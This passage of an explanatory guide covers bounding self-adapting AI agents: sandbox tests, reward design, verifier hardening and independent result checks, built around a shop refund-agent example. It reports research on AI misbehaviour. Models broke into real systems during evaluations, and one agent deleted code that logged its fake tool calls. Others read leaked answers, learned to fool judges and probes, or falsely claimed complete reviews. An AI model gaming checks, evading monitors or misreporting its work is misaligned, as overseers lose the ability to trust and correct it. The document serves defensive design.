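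The harness must also limit where it reads settings from. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code with the same basic cause. The program processed content from a project folder before the user had confirmed that the folder was trustworthy, so a stranger's project could run commands on the user's machine. A self-adapting agent creates a similar risk when it writes to a folder that the harness reads at its next start.

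### When the agent changes itself

A fixed agent needs its limits set only once per task, but a self-adapting agent may later write a new tool, and the operator then has to decide what that tool can reach. The simplest rule is that adaptation never widens permissions. A new tool runs in the agent's existing sandbox, with access to the same folders, addresses and credentials. If it needs more access, a person changes the settings.

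The same goes for memory. Suppose the shop's agent writes itself a note that a manager has approved refunds of up to $200. The note may change what the agent requests, but the harness must still enforce the limit in its own settings. Anthropic points out that a malicious instruction becomes more dangerous once it is in memory, because the agent reloads it at every start.

Tools can also change without the agent's involvement. An operator can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the owner of a tool on a remote server can change it at any time after the operator approves it.

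State shared between runs is harder to control. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) compares that year's incidents at three AI companies and warns that any storage several runs can write to may become a common memory. One run can leave a working method or a credential there, and a later run can pick it up. Runs that may each look properly bounded can then do things together that none of them could do alone. OpenAI's agents passed techniques to one another in this way before they broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

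Raftari recommends giving each run its own writable storage and short-lived credentials. A self-adapting agent can't follow this completely, because learning requires something to pass from one run to the next, but it can limit this to one controlled channel. In the shop, the 1,000 daily ticket runs would be unable to write to memory, and only the nightly job could propose changes to it. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in one customer's message could affect every later ticket that day.

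### Testing the boundary before and during each run

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported a failure of the most basic limit on what an agent can reach. Anthropic had been testing Claude models on exercises in which the model attacks a fictional organisation's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

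Google's Gemini accessed three companies' systems in May 2026 during a similar exercise, also run by Irregular. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), internet access was again available by accident, and Irregular confirmed that the same security issues caused the incidents at other companies.

Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. One of Anthropic's models also stopped, another recognised that the systems were real but carried on, and a third talked itself back into believing that everything was simulated. The models that stopped had already gained access. These were hacking exercises with some of the usual safeguards turned off, so they are weak evidence of how a customer-service agent would behave, but anyone could make the same configuration error. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had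 not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic could not reach the third at first.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

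The same practice works for an ordinary business agent. Before each run, the shop's harness could start a short test script inside the sandbox that the agent is about to use:

1. The script attempts things that must fail, such as contacting an unlisted address, opening a file outside the mounted folders, editing the settings and refunding a test order that belongs to a different customer.
2. It attempts things that must succeed, such as reading a permitted test order. If these fail too, the tool connection may simply be down, and the failures in step 1 prove nothing.
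3. It searches the sandbox for credentials, and the harness compares the settings with the hash of the approved copy.
4. The harness starts the agent only if every result is as expected.

A boundary can also fail during a run, for instance when an engineer changes a network rule. The harness should therefore repeat the forbidden attempts at intervals and end the run if one succeeds or if the agent contacts an unexpected address. For its own evaluations, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

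Raftari proposes a further check on each action a, separate from the sandbox so that it still works if the sandbox fails:

Allow(a) = 1[a ∈ A] × 1[resource(a) ∈ W] × 1[risk(a) < τ] × 1[q is valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure blocks the action. A is the set of permitted actions, W is the list of permitted resources, τ is a risk threshold, and q is an authorisation that expires. In the shop, a $40 refund on the ticket's own order passes if the threshold is just above $40 and the authorisation is current. The same refund fails if the order belongs to someone else. Raftari has not tested the scheme, but Kanchi's results support the resource check.

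A script only finds the openings its author thought of. For high-risk agents, Anthropic recommends that the model itself look for weaknesses before a series of runs, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. People must supervise this test closely and run it without internet access, preferably inside a second sandbox. The model should have instructions to stop and report if it escapes. An operator should repeat the test after switching to a more capable model. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox merely to complete a task.

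### Whether tight bounds make an agent useless

Some limits make an agent less useful. An agent confined to a temporary container can't help with files on someone's laptop. Anthropic had to let Cowork's local tools run outside the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer.

Many limits hinder agents less than people expect, and some make them more useful. When Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, requests for permission fell by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside a space where mistakes were contained. Moving the harness out of the container in Managed Agents cut the median wait for a first response by roughly 60%, since sessions that didn't need a container no longer waited for one. Kanchi's agents also finished more work under enforcement, but probably largely because they had been obstructing each other, a problem a single agent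 doesn't have.

How much the limits hinder an agent depends mostly on how well they fit its job. The shop's agent needs to read orders, reply to the customer on the ticket and issue refunds, so it can do its work with the rest of the internet blocked. The same block would hinder a research assistant that must browse unfamiliar websites much more. Its operator could allow browsing but withhold private data and the ability to change anything outside the sandbox. When a limit blocks a legitimate task, the refused call shows which permission was missing, and a person can add that one permission to the settings.

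## Designing rewards that shortcuts do not satisfy

Capability bounds limit what an agent can reach, but within them it still adapts towards whatever earns reward. All 150 wrong refunds on the shop's bad day were within the agent's bounds, and it had learned to issue them because refunds earned high customer ratings. The operator therefore needs a reward that the agent can earn only by doing the job.

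Most of the evidence comes from programming agents and from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A nightly update that keeps whatever scored well has a similar effect on an agent's memory, so the design steps should also apply there, even if the percentages differ.

### Why optimisation widens the gap

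The operator wants an intended result, such as a correct refund decision, but a verifier can only compute a measured reward, such as a five-star rating. Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that every verifier is only a proxy for intent. A verifier can fail good work (a false negative) or pass bad work (a false positive). In reward hacking, the agent exploits a false positive.

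A proxy that is accurate at first can become misleading even if it never changes, because adaptation changes the mix of work it scores. Suppose honest work passes 40% of the time, a shortcut that does none of the work passes 90% of the time, and the agent takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts. Suppose also that each round of adaptation scales the frequency of each behaviour by its pass rate. The ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 per round, and after six rounds shortcuts make up 57% of attempts. The measured pass rate rises from 40.5% to 68.4%, while the share of tasks the agent really completes falls from 39.6% to 17.3%.

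Real training is less regular, but the Qwen team saw the same divergence. In one run without safeguards, the pass rate stayed high while the share of legitimate solutions fell sharply late in training.

A shortcut can also spread through memory alone. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models had full memory of the earlier games, and the answer was hidden in a file they could open. They often needed several games to find the file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Part of this may reflect differences between the models, since a model that cheats once probably cheats often.

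### Three qualities of a verifier

The Qwen team judges a verifier by three qualities, and each of the common verifiers lacks one. Scalability is whether it can cheaply produce as many scores as training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the real intent the score reflects. Robustness is whether its scores remain reliable across varied inputs and against an agent that is learning to exploit them.

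| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | No, they cover only a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger agent learns to exploit them |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, model judges that looked at code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the trained models wrote more and more of it. A judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser avoided the problem, because extra code did not make the page work better.

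The Qwen team also treats users as verifiers, and considers them the most faithful ones because the intent is theirs. Its users were senior software engineers, who gain nothing from praising bad code. But a shop customer who wants a refund gains from getting one whether or not it is due. The Qwen team's labelling scheme is useful in such cases because it records whether the user was pleased separately from whether the user's judgment was fair.

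### Auditing for wrong solutions that pass

Before using a set of tasks for training, the operator should find out what else passes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tests and repairs programming tasks in three steps:

1. An attacking model writes solutions that pass the task's tests without solving the problem.
2. A script runs each one beside a known correct fix on further inputs. The solution counts as an exploit only if the two behave differently.
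3. A model writes a new test to block each exploit. The test stays only if the correct fix passes it and the exploit fails it.

The second step prevents correct fixes from being mislabeled as exploits. When the attacker had not seen the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix.

Rajan also ran the comparison on 873 trajectories that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to train an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4%, the solution gave a different answer from the correct fix on a case that the task described. This is an upper bound on the error rate, because many differences were harmless changes in ordering or formatting. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and a second model's review gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled the cases. One wrong fix detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared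 table.

Newer benchmarks can also be exploited. After engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Rajan still found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Audit results also depend on which model searches for exploits. On one set of 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% and the newer Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%, so an operator should repeat the audit when a stronger model comes out.

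Repair tests need as much checking as the original tests. Of 105 model-written repair tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix, so using them would have penalised correct work. In one run, a model judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

For work other than code, Rajan corrupted correct outputs in known ways and checked whether the grader detected the errors. In five of 40 scientific tasks, the grader accepted clearly wrong outputs. The shop could run the same test by taking a few hundred correct refund decisions from past tickets, reversing some of them, and confirming that the reward falls for each reversal.

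### Removing leaked answers

An agent can pass a task without solving it if it can find the answer. Programming tasks often come from real projects, whose version history may contain the official fix. The Qwen team deletes the later history and turns off network access for tasks that don't need it.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measures how often agents use a leaked answer. It adds a folder with the reference solution and the hidden tests to 89 command-line tasks, and a file watcher records every access. Five models attempted each task under five sets of instructions, for 2,225 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files under three of those sets.

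| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is the most realistic, because an operator who knew about a leak would remove it. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four models and failed for Gemini. Even the explicit ban left room for interpretation. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could run the scripts in the folder as long as it did not read them.

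The watcher detects only the planted shortcuts, so total reward hacking may be higher. Opening a file is not always deceptive, however. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

### Grading where the agent cannot write

A verifier is easy to defeat if it relies on evidence that the agent controls. Zhang and colleagues found this when they gave their Darwin Gödel Machine a goal other than its usual coding benchmark. The underlying model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text, and the system was supposed to rewrite its own code to stop this. To detect fake calls, the harness inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran, so the same markers in the model's text meant that it was imitating a tool call.

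One version of the agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the fake calls continued. The best version without such a hack scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and reported that such hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible. However, the markers were still in code that the agent could edit.

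Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe a grading procedure that treats the agent's code as potentially hostile:

- **Rebuild the work.** The verifier copies the agent's source files to a separate container and builds the program again, ignoring any finished program the agent left behind.
- **Protect the score.** The agent's code runs under an account that can neither read the expected answers nor write the reward file.
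- **Fail tests that do not run.** A step earns zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than expected, or if grading exceeds its time limit.
- **Hide and vary the cases.** The agent gets some public checks to work with, but the verifier mostly grades on other inputs, some of which it generates at the time of grading.

Several of these rules came from attacks that worked on early versions. In one, a background process rewrote the reward file after grading. In another, a program meant for fast encryption stored its outputs and returned them when an input was repeated. It appeared to run 194 times faster than the original code, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call.

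*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such attacks. The system first moves grading into a separate sandbox. One model then reads the verifier's code and looks for ways to cheat, and another repairs each weakness the first finds. A repair takes effect only if known honest solutions still pass and a fresh agent can still solve the task. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one making the repairs, did on 102 tasks.

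| Grading set-up | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without seeing the verifier | Attacks that succeed with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate sandbox and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separating the sandbox took little effort and more than halved the success of ordinary attacks. It did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the verifier's code, and repairing the code only partly solved this, so the operator should also keep the code secret. Without the checks on each repair, honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time.

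The shop's harness can follow the same rules. It should use the original order record to work out whether a refund was due, rather than the case notes, which the agent wrote and could have got wrong. If the order database is down, the agent should earn no reward for the ticket until the check can run. Practice tickets should vary the dates, amounts and wording so that the agent can't do well by memorising examples.

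### Combining several scores

Operators often want more than one thing, such as correct decisions and satisfied customers. If the reward simply adds the scores for each, a high score on one can make up for failure on the other. In Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a model wrote short biographies and earned a reward that combined detail, accuracy and quality. It learned to pack in invented facts because the gain in detail outweighed the loss in accuracy.

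In *Multi-step SWE*, tasks that ask for faster code multiply two scores:

r = c × v

Here c is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the code is fast enough and 0 otherwise. Speed adds to the reward only if the output is correct.

The shop can use the same form, with c as 1 when the refund decision matches the policy and v as the customer's rating. Giving a refund that was not due, or refusing one that was, then earns zero whatever the customer's rating. On the bad day, none of the 150 wrong refunds would have entered the memory as a success. The agent would still have a reason to be polite and quick, because the rating counts whenever the decision is right.

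### Watching how the agent reached the result

A final result can look correct even if the agent copied it. The Qwen team reviewed its model's training attempts for suspicious behaviour and compared the pass rate of attempts showing each kind of behaviour with the overall pass rate of 59.99%.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's version history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
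| Tampering with the expected test results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Writing the fix around the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |

The Qwen team had already closed many leaks and interprets the negative figures as a sign that this removed much of the advantage of shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that agents turn to shortcuts on tasks they are already failing. Retrieving the solution was clearly associated with success, though only a small share of attempts involved it.

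To discourage such behaviour, the Qwen team logged every command, network access and file the model opened, and reduced the reward when the log matched any of a list of high-risk patterns. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of attempts and added new shortcuts to the list. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

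The total pass rate, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.79% to 61.09%. An operator who looked only at that number would have preferred the version that cheated. An important weakness of the result is that "clean" means the monitor raised no flag, and the model had trained against that same monitor. Any shortcut it had learned to hide would count as clean.

### Letting the agent report that it is blocked

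If an agent can earn reward on an impossible task only by faking success, the reward encourages cheating. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni gave four models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, and the models cheated on 78–100% of these tasks.

Impossible tasks are often created by accident. The Qwen team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be badly made. Some depended on a private discussion that the model could not read. Difficult tasks also encourage cheating, even when they are possible. When Wong and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks with a loophole, it learned to cheat in all ten runs on the hard set and in 60% of runs on an easier one.

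The remedy is to accept "blocked" or "impossible" as an outcome, with a small reward if the agent names the obstacle and the verifier can confirm it. Agents don't reliably report obstacles unprompted. In *Multi-step SWE*, they reported completion without mentioning any problem in 52% of the steps they failed. In another 26%, they listed specific failures. That is the behaviour to encourage, although the agents usually still had time to keep working.

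For the shop's agent, the acceptable outcome is to pass the ticket to a colleague, which should earn some reward when the order record is missing or the policy is unclear, even if the customer gives a low rating because of the delay.

### How much detection is enough

Whether a shortcut pays depends on the chance of detection. Take the earlier figures, in which honest work succeeds 40% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time, and let a pass earn 1. If the monitor detects a shortcut with probability d, the agent loses the reward and pays a penalty L. The expected rewards are:

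honest work: 0.4

shortcut: (1 − d) × 0.9 − d × L

The agent no longer gains by taking the shortcut when d, the share of shortcuts the monitor catches, is greater than 0.5 / (0.9 + L), where L is the penalty beyond the lost reward. The monitor has to catch about 56% of shortcuts if there is no such penalty (L = 0), but only about 26% if the penalty is as large as the reward (L = 1).

A larger penalty therefore makes up for a weaker monitor only if the monitor rarely flags honest work. If it wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts and L = 1, honest work is worth 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26, and the required detection rate rises to 34%. With L = 4, honest work is worth −0.04, so the agent does better by not attempting the task.

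Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, and with L = 1 and no false alarms, the monitor must catch 47% of shortcuts. If a justified report of being blocked earns 0.2, the monitor must catch only 37%. The reward for such a report has to stay well below 0.4, or the agent will give up on tasks it could have done.

Wong and colleagues made the same comparison for a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. On a scale where correct code earned 3 points, the expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Training results with the simulated monitors broadly matched calculations like this.

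### Whether penalties teach concealment

The calculation treats d as fixed, but an agent that loses reward only when the monitor catches it can learn to avoid detection. In the example with L = 1, a monitor that catches 60% of shortcuts is more than enough to deter them. If the agent learns to disguise them and the detection rate falls to 20%, the shortcut is worth 0.52, which makes it worth taking again.

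Wong and colleagues observed this with real monitors. Their model, Qwen3-4B, could pass programming tasks by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They penalised it whenever a monitor flagged an attempt. The monitor was either a model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. Simulated monitors of similar or lower accuracy did as well or better because their errors were random, which left the model no pattern to exploit.

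The model fooled the judge with simple tricks, such as adding an explanation after the code and printing labelled test results. Both were more common in cheating answers under the judge than in unmonitored runs, with the share containing an explanation rising from 5% to 29%. In a sample of the runs under the judge, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. A second judge is therefore only a partial safeguard. In runs with the probe, the model's internal activity shifted until cheating no longer looked suspicious to the probe.

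Results were more encouraging in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where a fixed penalty for detected cheating let the real success rate recover and keep improving. A larger penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tasks, from a rate of 0.38 to 0.15 on one set and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. These penalties were based on reliable information about whether the model had cheated, which an operator often lacks.

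How the penalty enters training may also matter. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared lowering the reward with building the monitor directly into the training objective, the quantity that the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce. Lowering the reward kept cheating near zero in all three runs. Most versions of the direct method eventually failed, and by step 720 none of their monitors flagged known examples of cheating at the original threshold. But Wong and colleagues found that lowering the reward taught their model to evade a probe, so lowering the reward is not a dependable protection on its own.

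Another option is to leave flagged attempts out of training instead of penalising them, so the model is never rewarded for looking innocent. Wong and colleagues found that this completely stopped the shift in internal activity that had defeated the probe, although some runs still learned kinds of cheating that the probe had never recognised. Leaving out attempts flagged by the judge brought no benefit. Stronger judges, more sensitive thresholds and easier tasks helped more. In the biography task, the basic judge had no effect, but an improved set-up cut the rate of invented facts by 86 percentage points. Wong and colleagues warn that monitoring can't replace careful task design.

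The operator needs to update the monitor as the agent changes, whatever method they choose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that looks for new forms of cheating during training and adds a penalty for each. Training with these penalties produced better answers in counselling and creative writing than training on the original reward alone. The system can only respond to cheating that has already appeared, so it works best after the operator has closed the known shortcuts.

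Planted shortcuts are a good way to check whether an agent has begun to conceal what it does, because a file watcher records that the agent opened a forbidden file whatever explanation the agent gives. The operator should use these results to evaluate the training but keep them out of the reward, because an agent penalised for opening planted files could learn to recognise them and keep using real leaks.

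## Checking results independently of the agent

A reward shapes what the agent does next time, so it can tolerate occasional errors that don't favour shortcuts. Any error in an acceptance check may reach a customer, because the check determines whether a finished piece of work is good enough to use.

A partial-credit score can be useful as a reward even when none of the work is acceptable as submitted. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, using the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Training could raise that score, but the output for every task would have needed revision or been rejected. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two in the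 title, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

As with planted shortcuts, the operator should keep the results of at least one acceptance check out of the agent's nightly update, so that the agent can't learn to evade that check.

### What an agent's own report is worth

The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how far an operator can trust the answer. They gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a folder of files, such as a security audit or a set of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to take in at once, and the instructions did not encourage cheating. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

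A script used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had opened. It was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The rate ranged from 59% to 96% across models.

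Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, so they could measure what the gaps cost.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

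The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest. A user who believed a false claim of completeness would have had no reason to look further.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agent to delegate parts of the job to sub-agents made the reviews more complete but did not make the reports more honest. When a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. Reports from more capable models in the same family were no more honest about gaps.

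These rates come from only five jobs, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates don't show how often a refund agent would misreport a ticket.

There is tentative evidence that the problem continues in newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes spending a few days testing Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. An automated grader marked some runs as cheating. peralice skimmed them and at first thought the grader was wrong, because Fable's explanations sounded legitimate. But the code used different numbers from the ones Fable had described, so human review adds little if the reviewer reads only the agent's explanation.

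### Four tests of independence

An operator can judge how independent a check is by asking four things about it:

- **Who judges?** The judge should have no stake in the work passing.
- **What evidence does the judge use?** As with rewards, the original order is better evidence than the agent's notes.
- **Who can alter or select that evidence?** Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe agents that repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. The scores were real, but the agents had chosen which ones to present, and researchers had to check every result.
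- **Does the judge share the agent's blind spots?** If both misread the refund policy in the same way, the judge will approve the agent's mistakes.

The table ranks the common options from least to most independent.

| Judge | Usual evidence | Can the agent alter the evidence? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own account | Yes | It shares every blind spot |
| A copy of the same model | The agent's transcript or summary | Often | It tends to make the same mistakes |
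| A different model | The agent's transcript or summary | Often | It may accept a convincing account |
| A deterministic check of the external system | Order and payment records | Not if the records are outside its bounds | It tests only the rules someone wrote down |
| The affected person | What happened to them | Only by influencing what they see | They may gain from a wrong result |
| An outside auditor | Records the auditor chooses | Not if they come straight from the source | Audits are slow and expensive |

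The most independent judge isn't always the most accurate. The shop's customers don't depend on the agent, and they will probably complain if it wrongly refuses them a refund, but they probably won't report receiving $40 by mistake.

### Whether a second model is enough

Many operators ask another model to review the agent's work, but a copy of the same model is a poor choice. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains in its discussion that a model checks an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the two. A copy therefore tends to agree with the original even when both are wrong.

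Models may also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that ranked answers to medical questions placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. The models favoured answers from their own model family by about as much, so a checker from the agent's family is little better than the agent's own model. Hiding the models' names barely reduced the bias.

Other research suggests that the bias is less uniform. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own work, nine marked it down and three had no clear bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent preference to judges being unsure about hard questions. When the paper corrected for this, the preference almost vanished on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a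 significant preference on a multiple-choice test.

A model from another company remains a sensible default as the judge, but the operator should test it on decisions known to be wrong. It also needs its own evidence, because the same false case note can mislead two unrelated models. *SCOUT* (2026) uses a separate agent that inspects the screen and files directly. It instructs this agent to judge by the final state and not to invent requirements. The second rule matters because an overly strict judge rejects good work.

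### Comparing the system before and after

A deterministic check avoids the judge's opinion altogether by looking at what changed in the external system. *StateForge* (2026) defines success for a tool-using agent as:

Diff(S₀, S_τ) ≡ Δ

S₀ is the state of the system before the task, S_τ is the state at the end, and Δ is the set of changes the task called for. The agent succeeds if the differences between S₀ and S_τ are exactly those in Δ, whatever steps it took.

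For a ticket that qualifies for a refund, Δ might be one $40 refund on the order. The check fails if the agent issued no refund, issued two, or also changed the delivery address. The harness must derive Δ from the refund policy and the original order. If it took Δ from the agent's own request, all 150 wrong refunds on the shop's bad day would pass, because each one matched that request.

Checking results independently catches failures that are easy to miss in the agent's output. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), agents worked with calendars, notes and email, and 95.4% of the failed runs included a change that was missing, incomplete or in the wrong place. The agents often produced plausible intermediate results without updating the real system.

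The harness should check the effect that matters as directly as possible. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) found that successful agents did this themselves, for example by previewing captions after turning them on rather than just checking the setting. For a refund, the payment provider's record is better evidence than a "refunded" label in the shop's own database.

### Confirming a change before reporting it

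An agent may also report success before it knows the result. *HINTBench* (2026) calls this a "state false report" and gives the example of an agent that tells a user it has sent an email after the email tool returned an error. Unclear results are harder to handle. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) points out that a tool's reply can be inconclusive whether or not the change happened. An agent that assumes failure and retries may pay a customer twice.

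In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a harness that must confirm the state an agent depends on before the agent can continue. The harness reads the state, retries up to five times at half-second intervals, and blocks the next action if the state is still unclear. It also checks for missing information and for missing authorisation.

The three checks were tested together on seven models in 144 simulated scenarios. The correct action was to pause in 120 of them and to go ahead in the other 24.

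| Set-up | Correctly paused | Correctly went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 50.8–80.0% | 25.0–91.7% |
| Rules in the prompt only | 63.3–83.3% | 4.2–83.3% |
| Checks in the harness | 87.5–90.8% | 75.0–91.7% |

Prompt rules made some models almost unusable. GPT-4o proceeded in 79.2% of the safe scenarios without the rules but only 4.2% with them. The harness did better on both measures for most models. However, only 24 of the scenarios that called for a pause involved an unconfirmed state, and the rates combine all three checks.

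Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian require confirmation before the next action. The shop can apply the same rule to the reply that tells a customer about a refund:

1. The agent requests the refund, and the harness sends the request to the payment provider.
2. The harness reads the provider's record, trying again a few times if the result is unclear.
3. If the record contains exactly one refund of the right amount on the right order, the agent may tell the customer that the shop has issued it.
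4. Otherwise, the agent tells the customer that the shop is looking into it, and the ticket goes to a colleague. The harness does not send the refund again, because the first request may have worked.

This procedure confirms that a refund happened. It doesn't establish that the refund was due, so the shop also needs the policy check.

### How many refunds a person should check

A program can check dates and amounts, but some decisions need judgement, such as whether a photograph shows a damaged product. For these, a person can review a random sample. If a share p of refunds is not due and the person checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

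P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On the shop's bad day, 150 of 200 refunds were not due, so p = 0.75. Checking five refunds that day would have taken a few minutes and found at least one that was not due with probability 1 − 0.25⁵, or 99.9%.

Rare errors need far more checks:

| Share of refunds not due | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |

The formula assumes sampling from a large pool, but the shop issues only 50 refunds on a normal day. An error rate of 2% means one of them is wrong, and a person would have to check 48 for a 95% chance of finding it. Small samples are good at detecting a collapse but poor at detecting a slow decline, so the shop could check five refunds a day for a collapse and pool the results over a month to look for a decline.

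A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If five checks find no errors, the shop can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 45%. It takes 149 clean checks to rule out a rate above 2% at the same confidence.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong refund. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, p falls from 0.02 to 0.016 and the number of checks required rises from 149 to 186. If the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstanding of the policy, more checks will not reveal the errors it causes.

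The harness should choose the sample at random after the agent has finished, so the agent can't know which cases a person will see. The sample should include tickets where the agent refused a refund, because reviewers who see only granted refunds will never find a customer who was wrongly refused one.

### Who checks the checker

A model that judges the agent's work can become outdated as the agent changes, so the operator will sometimes need to replace the judge, at the risk of choosing one that is simply more lenient.

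*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents and their evaluators improve together. In each period, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents while the system develops possible replacements for that evaluator. A replacement takes over only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as human grades or decisions to accept or reject a paper. Approval from the agents it will judge doesn't count. When the evaluator changes, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old one.

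The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the fifth percentile of a Beta distribution:

score = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + correct, 1 + wrong)

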